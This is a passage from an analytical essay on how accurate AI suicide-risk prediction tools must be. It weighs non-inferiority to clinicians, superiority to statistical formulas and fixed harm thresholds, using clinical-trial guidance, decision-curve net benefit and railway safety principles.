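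The inference depends on the old drug having worked in that trial. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued as part of an international agreement, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Two drugs will look similar whether both work or neither does, so a trial without assay sensitivity can pass a useless drug.

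The same thing can happen with predictions. Suppose a hospital will accept any tool whose specificity equals its clinicians' and whose sensitivity is less than 20 percentage points below theirs. It compares the clinicians with a program that flags 15% of patients at random.

| Among 10,000 patients | Clinicians | Random flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and came back | 496 | 240 |
| Flagged, and did not come back | 1,260 | 1,260 |
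| Sensitivity | 31% | 15% |
| Specificity | 85% | 85% |
| PPV | 28% | 16% |

The random program passes because, although its sensitivity is 16 points lower, the 95% confidence interval for the difference with this many patients is about 13 to 19 points, entirely inside the margin. The hospital could truthfully report that its tool was non-inferior to trained clinicians, even though its results contain no information about any patient.

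Flagging patients at random gives a sensitivity equal to the share flagged and a specificity equal to the share not flagged. A method's advantage over chance, at its own specificity, is therefore its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 100%. For the clinicians this is 31% + 85% − 100%, or 16 points, and the margin must be smaller than that. Similarly, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets the largest permissible margin for drugs, called M1, at the comparator's entire effect over placebo. Researchers normally use a smaller margin, M2, so that the new drug keeps a worthwhile part of that effect. To preserve at least half of the clinicians' advantage, the hospital would need a margin of no more than 8 points.

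Even an 8-point margin is too generous given the uncertainty in the clinicians' score. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) limits the margin to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the comparator's effect. The interval for the clinicians' pooled sensitivity starts at 18%, only 3 points above the 15% that random flagging achieves. (This treats the specificity as exactly 85%, though it is also uncertain.) To have an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin, a tool exactly as good as the clinicians would need a study with about 3,700 patients who came back, assuming that its errors were unrelated to the clinicians' errors. The eight evaluations of clinicians combined recorded 3,241 such outcomes.

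The clinicians' advantage also varies from place to place. In the eight evaluations it ranges from 5 points, among trainee psychiatrists in UK emergency departments, to 35 points in a US veterans' emergency department. A 10-point margin would rule out random flagging in five of the evaluations but let it through in the other three. The FDA describes a similar difficulty with drugs for depression and anxiety, which work but often fail to show it in well-run trials, so nobody can predict how large the effect will be in the next trial. Likewise, clinicians probably predict better than chance overall, but a hospital can't assume that its own clinicians do so by any particular amount. When a comparator often fails to beat placebo for no clear reason, the FDA advises that only a finding of superiority is interpretable.

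Poor data make the problem worse. If a quarter of the recorded repeat visits were really accidents unrelated to anyone's rating, the clinicians' measured advantage over random flagging would shrink from 16 points to 12. Such errors can help a new product pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas in a superiority trial they usually count against it, which gives its developer a reason to avoid them. *Through the looking glass* notes that non-inferiority trials have no internal check on assay sensitivity.

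### How standards can sink

A small margin may not keep AI close to clinicians' performance if the comparator keeps changing. Suppose a regulator requires each new tool to have a specificity of 85% and a sensitivity less than 5 points below that of the last approved method. Clinicians have a sensitivity of 31%, so a first tool with 27% passes. Tools with 23%, 19% and 15% can then pass in turn, each compared with the one before. At 85% specificity, random flagging also has a sensitivity of 15%, so the four approvals have removed the clinicians' entire advantage over chance, a quarter of it at each step.

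Drug trial researchers call this bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original, and shows how sloppy trials speed it up. If only 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment during a trial, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%, because the two groups become more alike. Something similar would happen in a hospital if clinicians saw the AI's score before giving their own rating.

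*A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing each margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled data, so that small losses cannot accumulate unnoticed. For suicide prediction, this would mean comparing every new tool with chance as well as with the last tool. Developers have a financial reason to resist strict margins, because smaller margins require larger, more expensive studies. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published drug trials, concluded that the margins researchers chose did not on average prevent treatment effects from eroding.

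### Beating the professional or beating chance

A defender of the relative standard can repair it by requiring the AI to do better than clinicians, since superiority is much easier to interpret. If the AI finds clearly more of the patients who come back, at the same specificity, then the study was able to detect a difference, and readers don't need to assume anything about how well clinicians usually do. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives similar advice for non-drug treatments, saying that testing for superiority is often more efficient where no well-established standard exists.

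This repair gives up the original claim that matching the professional is enough. It also excludes some useful tools. The FDA points out that a less effective treatment can still be worth having if it is safer, and an AI that only matched clinicians might give them more time to treat patients. A hospital that wanted such a tool would need another way to show that it works.

Adding a chance-level comparator provides one. The equivalent in medicine is a trial with three groups, in which patients receive the new drug, the old drug or a placebo. Such trials are often unethical because some patients go without a treatment known to work. That obstacle disappears for a prediction task. A researcher can calculate what random flagging would have achieved from the number of patients flagged, without changing anyone's care. It is hard to see why any study of an AI's predictions should leave this comparison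 out. (A trial of whether predictions improve patients' lives is another matter, because some patients would receive care at random.)

The weakness of this defense is that the comparison with chance replaces the comparison with professionals as the test of whether the AI has any value. If clinicians in some hospital do no better than chance, the AI has to beat chance to show that it has value, because matching the clinicians doesn't show this. The human score then matters mainly for deciding whether to switch methods.

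Neither fix establishes how accurate a tool must be. At a specificity of 85%, a tool with a sensitivity of 35% would beat both the average clinician and random flagging in a large enough study, but it would miss 1,040 of the 1,600 patients who come back. A hospital that must choose between the tool and its clinicians should prefer the tool, but that does not make the tool accurate enough to decide who goes without care.

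## The view that AI should beat the best statistical tool

A hospital that compares an AI system only with its clinicians may overlook a cheaper option. In many prediction tasks, a simple formula that adds up a few recorded facts does at least as well as experts. Suppose clinicians rank patients with an AUC of 0.58, a new AI system with 0.68 and an existing formula with 0.79. The AI beats the clinicians, but the hospital would rank patients better with the formula. On this view, an AI should have to beat the best statistical tool available, whether or not the hospital uses that tool.

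### Formulas and experts since the 1920s

The sociologist Ernest Burgess tried using a formula to predict which Illinois prisoners would reoffend if paroled. It gave each man one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. Burgess also compared the formula with two prison psychiatrists.

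| | Correct about men expected to keep parole | Correct about men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Formula | 86% | 51% |

The formula did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column. It also gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed this study and about a dozen others in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether clinicians or formulas predict more accurately when there are only a few possible outcomes and both have the same information. He concluded that formulas were seldom worse and often much better. Meehl did not want to replace clinicians, who might still have to observe the patient and record what the formula needs. He also thought them indispensable for open-ended questions. His comparison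 is little help in judging a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, because nobody has a formula for what to say.

By 1989, when Meehl returned to the question in *Science* with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, researchers had made nearly 100 such comparisons. The formula equalled or beat the clinicians in virtually all of them. In one, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 judges to use personality-test scores to decide whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. The average judge was right 62% of the time and the best judge 67%. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

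Two meta-analyses then measured the size of the advantage. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 comparisons from research on health and behaviour. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and used 48 comparisons in their strictest analysis. Recht reports how often each method performed better.

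| | Grove and colleagues | Ægisdóttir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 46% | 52% |
| About equal | 48% | 38% |
| Clinicians clearly better | under 6% | 10% |
| Formula's average gain in accuracy | about 10% | 13% |

Clinicians were more accurate than the formula in at most one comparison in ten, but ties were nearly as common as comparisons in which the formula was more accurate. The evidence is therefore stronger that formulas are seldom worse than experts than that they are usually much better. Even the weaker claim counts against using experts as the baseline, because a formula that only matches their accuracy is still cheaper for the hospital.

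### Why formulas win

Dawes, Faust and Meehl attributed part of the formulas' success to consistency. A formula gives the same answer for the same facts, while a clinician's rating can shift with tiredness, recent cases or the order in which the facts appear.

Suppose a clinician weighs the evidence perfectly and would reach an AUC of 0.79 if the ratings had no random variation. By a rough calculation, the AUC falls to 0.73 if two independent ratings of the same patient by this clinician correlate at only 0.6. (This assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread among patients with and without the outcome.) For the AUC to fall to 0.58, the correlation would have to be about 0.06, which is close to rating patients at random. Clinicians who score that low are probably also weighing the facts badly, or using a rating scale too coarse to express what they know.

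*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) presented evidence that formulas beat clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical facts, even when they give every fact the same weight instead of an ideal one. But the five-item scale that Taylor and colleagues built for repeat self-harm also used equal weights, and it did much worse than clinicians.

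Recht gives a more basic reason, which is that the way researchers keep score almost decides the winner in advance. They judge each method by its average score over many patients. Imagine sorting the patients into groups with identical records, and suppose that a share q of one group comes back. A method that sees only the record has to make the same prediction, p, for everyone in that group. One common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient comes back and 0 if not. The group's average error is then:

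q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so the best prediction is the rate at which people with that record come back. Other scoring rules can have a different best prediction, but it depends only on that rate and the rule.

In a group where 16% come back, predicting 16% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.1344. If a clinician instead predicts 10% for half the group and 22% for the other half, the error rises to 0.1380 if the halves don't actually differ, and falls to 0.1308 if they do come back at those rates. So a clinician can do better than predicting the true rate for everyone only by knowing something that is not in the record.

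In practice, nobody knows the true rates, so someone has to estimate them from past patients. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million possible records, most of which a hospital will never have seen. Recht shows that some statistical rule would do best on average, but a hospital still has to find out whether the model it is considering comes close to that rule. Recht also objects to judging by the average alone, because doctors and judges often consider benefits to the individual that these scores leave out.

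Meehl accepted that a clinician may know something decisive that the formula leaves out. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that should ignore the 90%. Such facts can be too rare for a formula to learn from. Meehl argued that researchers should also count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different.

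A hospital could do this with the invented AI in the 10,000-patient example, where 9% of the patients it does not flag still come back. Clinicians could flag additional patients when they thought the AI had missed something. If about 9% of those patients came back, the clinicians' flags would add no information, but if 40% did, the clinicians would be noticing something the AI does not. But facts as decisive as a broken leg are probably uncommon in this field. Hospital treatment for self-harm is one of the strongest warning signs, yet only 16% of patients treated for it return to hospital for self-harm within a year.

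### Clinicians and models on the same patients

The AUCs of 0.58 for the clinicians and 0.79 for the formula come from *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* (Tran, Luo and colleagues, 2014). The study covered 7,399 patients whom a regional health service in Australia had assessed for suicide risk. Clinicians graded 18 items, such as hopelessness and earlier attempts, and rated the overall risk as low, medium or high. The formula was a form of regression that used records from before the assessment, including diagnoses, emergency visits and changes of address.

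The researchers built the model on about two-thirds of the patients and tested both methods on the other 2,488. For high-lethality events within 90 days, the clinicians' AUC was 0.58 (0.50 to 0.66) and the model's was 0.79 (0.72 to 0.84). At the clinicians' specificity of 97%, the model found 28% of the patients who had such an event, while the clinicians found 8%.

The study's design probably exaggerates this gap. The assessments were done mainly to document, for legal reasons, that someone had considered suicide risk, so clinicians may not have put much effort into prediction. The researchers also adjusted the model until it performed similarly on the patients used to build it and the patients used to test it, so the test was not fully independent.

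A second comparison added moderate events to the outcome. The clinicians' AUC was 0.53 and the model's was again 0.79, but this result is harder to interpret because the moderate events included drug and alcohol disorders, delirium and superficial injuries. Records can show that someone who often comes to the emergency department will probably return, but a clinician rating suicide risk is not trying to predict that.

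Tran and colleagues also built a model from the clinicians' own 18 items and basic demographics. It too outperformed the clinicians' overall rating, as did the models in the later, much larger Boston study.

In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022), clinicians estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each of 1,818 patients was to attempt suicide within one month and within six months. The patients had come to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems. They also answered a questionnaire on a tablet, which took 25 minutes on average, and a program calculated a risk score from their records. About 13% attempted suicide within a month and 22% within six months, after the researchers adjusted for the many patients who did not complete the follow-up surveys.

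| Information used | AUC at 1 month | AUC at 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patients' own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patients' answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The standard errors are between 0.03 and 0.05, so chance could explain the gap between clinicians and records at one month. It is much less likely to explain the gap between clinicians and patients' answers at six months.

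The clinicians' scores don't quite measure unaided judgement, because the researchers fitted a model to everything the clinicians reported, including their confidence and whether the patient had recently had suicidal thoughts. This probably raised their scores. On the other hand, the clinicians estimated how likely an attempt would be if the patient went untreated, and many patients presumably did receive treatment.

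Patients' own answers were the most useful single source. A model given the records and only 20 of those answers reached a one-month AUC of 0.77, the same as with the whole questionnaire. The best statistical tool may therefore depend heavily on asking people about themselves, and an AI that reads only hospital records could predict better than the clinicians but worse than a questionnaire.

The results were closer in a small Swedish study of adolescents who injured themselves without suicidal intent. Pontén, Flygare and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, had clinicians use their "clinical hunch" to predict which patients would have stopped injuring themselves a month after a 12-week online therapy. The clinicians were right about 63% of patients and a machine-learning model about 67%. The difference, roughly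 five patients out of 131, was not statistically significant. The model used 44 facts about each patient but had only 138 patients to learn from, so a model with more data might have done better. The clinicians may have been too optimistic, since they expected 98% of the patients to improve.

### Models and screening questions

Other researchers have compared models with screening, in which staff ask every patient a few set questions. A set of questions with a fixed rule for a positive result is a simple statistical tool. These comparisons therefore help to identify the best statistical tool, although they do not measure clinicians' judgement.

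*Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,896 emergency visits by 7,897 patients, almost all American Indian, at one site of the US Indian Health Service. A suicide attempt or death followed within 90 days of 102 visits (0.4%). The screening tool had four main questions, about wishing to die, feeling better off dead, thoughts of suicide and past attempts. The model used several years of health records. The table's counts for the model are estimates based on its reported error rates.

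| Method | Visits flagged | Flagged visits followed by an attempt or death | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening questions | 824 | 18 | 18% | 2.2% |
| Model, high cutoff | about 1,250 | 44 | 43% | 3.5% |
| Model, lower cutoff | about 6,750 | 80 | 78% | 1.2% |

At the high cutoff, the model flagged about 50% more visits than the questions did and found more than twice as many of the visits that preceded an attempt or death. None of the patients who died by suicide had screened positive at any visit in the 90 days before death. However, the model's inputs included earlier screening results, so Goklish and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly. The 102 visits also came from only 55 patients, which makes all the sensitivities imprecise.

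Goklish and colleagues also summarise a study by Aseltine and colleagues (2025) in a children's emergency department, where algorithms had higher sensitivity than screening when both flagged the same share of patients.

### Two sceptical reviews

The case for machine learning is weaker for deaths by suicide. Corke and colleagues pooled 102 prediction models covering 106,902 suicides. People whom machine-learning models classified as high risk had 11.6 times the odds of suicide (confidence interval 6.0 to 22.3), compared with 4.7 times for clinical judgement. The machine-learning figure is 2.5 times as large, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two confidence intervals imply that the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 7, so machine learning could be slightly worse than clinical judgement at predicting suicide or several times better.

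This comparison is also less direct than those of Tran and Nock, because the two odds ratios come from different patients. It probably favours the models, because Corke and colleagues left out validation studies, which test a finished model on new patients, and models usually perform better on the data used to build them. Among the formulas that did not use machine learning, those with more risk factors did no better than those with fewer, so the best available tool could use only a few.

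Spittal and colleagues are more pessimistic. They combined 53 studies of machine learning, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95% and positive predictive value from 6% to 17%, depending on the outcome and study design. They judged the algorithms no better than the traditional risk scales that hospitals have used for decades.

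If that is right, machine learning fails the test of beating the best statistical tool, however badly clinicians do. But the review pooled only studies of machine learning, so its comparison with scales relies on other studies of other patients. The results also depend on the cutoff. Where a study reported several, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the top 5% of scores, which keeps specificity high but lowers sensitivity. They also rated most of the studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias. A convincing comparison would have to test a good scale and a good model on the same patients.

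### Better than clinicians and still not useful

A model can beat clinicians on the same patients and still be too inaccurate to use. The table applies the error rates from Tran and colleagues to 10,000 similar patients, 203 of whom would have a high-lethality event within 90 days.

| | Clinicians | Model, same specificity | Model, lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and had an event | 16 | 57 | 142 |
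| Flagged, and had no event | 294 | 294 | 2,743 |
| Not flagged, and had an event | 187 | 146 | 61 |
| PPV | 5% | 16% | 5% |

With the same number of false alarms, the model finds 41 more of the 203 patients who will have an event, and each flag is three times as likely to be right. Yet it still misses 146 of those patients, and five out of six flags are wrong. The lower cutoff reduces the number missed to 61 but adds about 2,400 false alarms. The Boston study has the same problem. Spittal and colleagues list its PPV as 2.2%, so about 98 of every 100 flags were wrong.

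Whether a flag is good enough to act on depends on what the hospital would do in response, and on how bad a missed case or a needless intervention would be. Spittal and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

Nock and colleagues are more positive about their own model. The 29% of patients it ranked highest made 65% of the suicide attempts in the following month, and 31% of those patients attempted suicide. They consider a PPV above 20% to 30% high enough to act on. However, much of the model's PPV comes from the high rate of attempts in the test group, where about 14% of all patients attempted suicide within the month. A flag multiplied the odds of an attempt by only 2.8, not far above the ratio of 2.07 for clinicians in the pooled studies of self-harm.

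Nock and colleagues also point out that even the lowest-risk patients in this group were at enough risk to justify cheap measures, such as help writing a safety plan for a crisis. Every patient in the group should get those measures, so a model cannot improve the decision about who gets them, however well it ranks patients. It could still help a hospital allocate expensive care, such as admission or intensive case management.

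### When no good tool is available

A practical objection to using the best statistical tool as the comparator is that many hospitals do not have it. The Australian health service had kept its 18-item checklist for more than 13 years because nobody had shown that another risk score worked better. A records model needs detailed electronic records and staff to maintain it. Recht notes that statistical rules soon lose accuracy as populations change, but medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades. Even four screening questions can be hard to deliver, and the Indian Health Service site documented a result for only 63% of emergency visits. If a regulator rejected an AI because it performed worse than a published model, a hospital without that model would have only its clinicians' judgement, which may be worse than both.

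A defender of this standard can reply that a hospital doesn't have to use a tool to compare an AI with it. To test the AI, the hospital must already record which patients the AI flagged and which later harmed themselves. An analyst can then test a published formula on the same patients, if their records contain the information it needs.

Models built elsewhere sometimes work well. In the 2026 study, researchers tested a model from a network of other US health systems on Indian Health Service patients before building a local one. The borrowed model had an AUC of 0.81, almost as high as the local model's 0.83. Another borrowed model, from Vanderbilt University, did worse, so a hospital cannot assume that a published result will hold for its own patients.

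This reply is convincing for evaluation, because if an AI does worse than a simple formula, its extra complexity has no demonstrated benefit. It is less convincing as a rule for approval. Such a rule is easiest to defend when the better tool is one the hospital could adopt instead, such as a short questionnaire.

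## The view that AI should meet a fixed limit on harm

An AI system can beat both the clinicians and the best available formula and still miss most of the patients who go on to harm themselves. Some people therefore want AI to meet an absolute threshold, which stays the same however well people or other tools perform.

### An error harms the patient whoever makes it

The main argument for a fixed limit concerns the harm to the patient. Suppose an AI wrongly rates someone as low risk, and that person goes home without extra care and self-harms. It is no consolation to them that a clinician would probably have made the same mistake. Under a relative standard, however, the hospital can accept the mistake because clinicians make it so often.

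A relative standard is also most lenient on the tasks that people do worst. If clinicians miss 5% of the cases of some disease, an AI can miss 5% and pass, but for self-harm, where the pooled studies suggest that clinicians miss 69%, it could miss 69% and pass. It is hard to see why patients should get less protection merely because clinicians find their condition harder to predict.

The protection would vary between hospitals too. In one evaluation at UK emergency departments, mental health professionals had a sensitivity of 17% and a specificity of 90%. At a US emergency department for veterans, the specificity was the same but the sensitivity was 45%. An AI with a sensitivity of 30% at that specificity would pass in the UK and fail in the US, although in both places it would miss 70% of the patients who self-harm.

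A fixed limit also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't point to somebody else's failures. According to Digital Health Insights' *AI chatbots fail key safety tests in mental-health study* (2025), a Stanford-led team argues that developers of therapy chatbots should demonstrate safety before release, so that vulnerable patients do not have to accept the risk.

I think these arguments show that a low human score is not evidence that an AI is safe. They don't settle how many errors are too many, or what should happen to patients if nothing meets the limit.

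### Deriving a limit from the costs of errors

One way to choose a limit is to start with the decision that the prediction is for. Suppose a hospital is considering extra care for a patient whose chance of coming back after self-harm is p. Let B be the benefit of giving that care to someone who would otherwise come back, and H the harm of giving it to someone who would not. H includes money, staff time and intrusion into the patient's life. The care is worth giving when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

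p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal when p = H ÷ (B + H). This is the treatment threshold, the risk at which intervening becomes worthwhile. If failing to help a patient who will come back is 9 times as bad as a needless intervention, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed this approach in the 1970s. Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the choice of whether to run a diagnostic test first. They derived two thresholds from the test's reliability and risks and from the benefits and risks of treatment. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, because its result can't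 change the decision outside that range.

Few doctors could say offhand what B and H are, but many could say how many biopsies they would be willing to do to find one dangerous prostate cancer. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of a doctor who would do at most 10, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%.

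A more effective treatment has a lower threshold. In another of their examples, a drug meant to prevent heart attacks has a side effect that is as bad as a heart attack and occurs in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, taking it makes sense only for patients with at least a 10% risk of having one. If it prevents a fifth, a 5% risk is enough.

There is therefore no single suicide-risk threshold for every intervention. A follow-up phone call costs little and rarely hurts anyone, so it can be worthwhile even at a very low risk. Detaining someone in hospital against their will is justified only at a much higher risk. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* similarly concludes that low PPVs rule out relying on models for involuntary holds, but that models may still help decide who gets low-risk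 interventions.

### Net benefit for the 10,000 patients

Once a hospital has a threshold, it can give every method a score. Vickers and a colleague introduced the score, called net benefit, in 2006:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (flagged patients who come back), FP is the number of false positives (flagged patients who do not), N is the number of patients assessed, and p is the treatment threshold. The ratio p/(1 − p) equals H/B, so it converts needless interventions into the same unit as useful ones. At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

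The AI in the 10,000-patient example has 800 true positives and 420 false positives. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.042 × 1/9, or about 0.075. This is equivalent to finding 753 of the patients who will come back, with no false alarms.

Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing each method with two policies that require no prediction: helping everyone, and helping nobody, which always scores zero.

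| Threshold | How many times worse a missed case is than a needless intervention | Clinicians | AI | Help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.116 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.036 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | 0.070 | −0.050 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.004 | 0.062 | −0.200 |

The AI beats the clinicians at every threshold because it finds more of the patients who come back and raises fewer false alarms. But at the 5% threshold, the hospital would do better to help every patient than to use the AI to choose whom to help. A study that compared the AI only with clinicians would report a clear success without showing that helping everyone is better.

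This is because 9.1% of the patients the AI does not flag still come back. If help is worthwhile at a risk of 5%, those patients should get it too. The AI is the best of the four options only when the threshold is between that 9.1% and 65.6%, the risk among flagged patients. The corresponding range for the clinicians is 13.4% to 28.2%. Outside that range, the hospital would do better to ignore their ratings and treat all patients alike, even without the AI.

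The treatment threshold sets a fixed limit that does not depend on how well anyone else predicts. The patients a method flags should have a risk above the threshold, and the rest should have a risk below it. With a threshold of 10%, the AI meets this standard but the clinicians do not.

A hospital may be unable to help all 10,000 patients. If it has room for 1,220, filling those places at random would reach about 195 of the people who will come back, while giving them to the patients the AI flags would reach 800. This scarcity should be counted in H, because giving a place to someone who does not need it takes that place from someone else. Counting it raises the threshold, which strengthens the case for prediction.

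The pattern also appears in real data. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* studied people taking prescribed medicines for opioid dependence, and compared screening everyone with screening only those a machine-learning model selected. The two policies had similar net benefit up to a threshold of 0.06%, and the model did better above that. Simpler rules based on a few risk markers did worse than screening everyone at thresholds up to 0.1%.

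Net benefit also depends on calibration, which is whether 10% of the patients a model gives a 10% risk do come back. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by 10. Its AUC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse treatment. A good AUC therefore can't show that a model meets a limit of this kind.

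### Whether a low PPV makes a model useless

Researchers have disagreed about whether a very low PPV disqualifies a suicide prediction model. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of 64 models, with more than 14 million participants. Most models classified people well overall, with a score of at least 0.80, but most had a PPV of 1% or less for deaths by suicide. They described the models' accuracy in predicting a future event as near zero and judged them not ready for clinical use.

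Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, call the argument from low positive predictive value (PPV) incorrect. They built a model from the records of 391,018 psychiatric admissions of US veterans. Of the 5% of patients it ranked at highest risk, 1.2% died by suicide within a year. These deaths made up 22% of all suicides among the patients in that period.

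Kessler and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such a model by net benefit, which can be positive at a low PPV if unnecessary interventions have only minor downsides. They compare this with statins, which doctors prescribe to many people with mildly raised cholesterol. Health systems consider statins good value even though the equivalent annual PPV is 0.75% and preventing one case of cardiovascular disease takes nearly 500 person-years of treatment.

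The comparison shows that a PPV of around 1% can be enough, but not that it is enough for suicide prediction. Trials have established that statins work, whereas Kessler and colleagues concede that they do not know whether the intensive follow-up they have in mind would prevent suicides. *Suicide prediction models* (2019), another review that Kessler led, accepts that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do more harm than good. It also says that nobody can fairly assess better tools without evidence on whether preventive interventions work.

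By 2020 the two sides agreed that the tools were not ready but disagreed about why. I find Kessler's reason more convincing, since the same PPV can be too low for detention and more than adequate for a phone call. If the obstacle is missing evidence about treatment, as Kessler argues, researchers need trials rather than much better predictors, which may not exist for so rare an outcome.

Critics also worry that a clinician will see a low score and deny care to someone who needs it. Kessler and colleagues reply that clinicians' own judgement is no more accurate. That is a good reason to prefer a model to unaided judgement, but the argument is relative. Someone who believes in a fixed limit can reasonably reject it, because a patient whom the model wrongly classifies as low risk may still go without care.

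### How accurate a model must be to be worth its cost

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues (2021) tried to calculate the missing limit for American adults who have a primary care doctor. They simulated a health system that uses a prediction method to find high-risk patients, pays for a short extra appointment with each one, and then offers one of two interventions. The cheaper one was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, and the other was cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment.

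They counted the programme as worthwhile if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year (one year in full health).

| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Health care cost per treated patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed, suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
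| PPV needed, deaths by suicide | 0.07% | 0.15% |

These requirements are far below what most people would expect. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the fact that so much is lost in a suicide, and point out that doctors act on similar risks in other areas of medicine. For example, US guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

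Three published models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at a specificity of 95%. All three meet the requirement for phone calls, and the most sensitive also meets the requirement for CBT. For suicide in the general population, the hypothetical AI's PPV of 0.10% is high enough for calls but not for CBT, and the clinicians' PPV of 0.02% is too low for either.

The required PPV hardly depends on how common suicide attempts are. When Ross and colleagues halved the population's risk, the sensitivity needed for CBT rose to 72%, and when they doubled it, the sensitivity needed fell to 18%. The PPV needed for predicting attempts stayed between 1.6% and 1.7%. This is expected given the treatment threshold, because the decision to treat depends on the patient's risk, not on how many others share it. A regulator that wanted one limit for many kinds of patient would therefore do better to set it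 on PPV than on sensitivity.

Other assumptions have a larger effect on the sensitivity needed. If the interventions worked half as well, it would double to 34% for calls and 74% for CBT. With a stricter limit of $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year, calls would need a sensitivity of 57% instead of 17%, which none of the three models reaches. Even in the main analysis, the 95% confidence interval for that 17% is 7% to 37%.

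The effectiveness figures are the weakest part of the calculation. Most come from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. A primary care patient who gets an unexpected call because of a computer's score may react quite differently. Ross and colleagues consider their results a reason to start pilot projects but think large-scale use would be premature.

Three years later, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, still knew of no study that had measured how using any suicide prediction model affects patients. They are otherwise optimistic about prediction, and Fazel has helped to develop several such tools. They cite an economic simulation of one of these tools, for people with severe mental illness in England, which found that acting on risks above 1% would save money and slightly improve health. *Prediction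 models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, found that more than 90% of models had never been tested on new groups of patients, though five of those that had been tested performed well.

### Three rules for railway safety

Railway engineers have used both relative and absolute rules for decades. The European standard EN 50126 describes three principles for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50126-2* (2007) gives guidance on applying them.

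The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing system it resembles. The new system may be worse in one respect if it is better in another. This is a relative standard, much like asking an AI to match clinicians.

The German principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die of natural causes, children between about 5 and 15. That rate is roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of it, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year, because everyone is exposed to many such systems at once. The limit does not depend on how safe earlier trains were.

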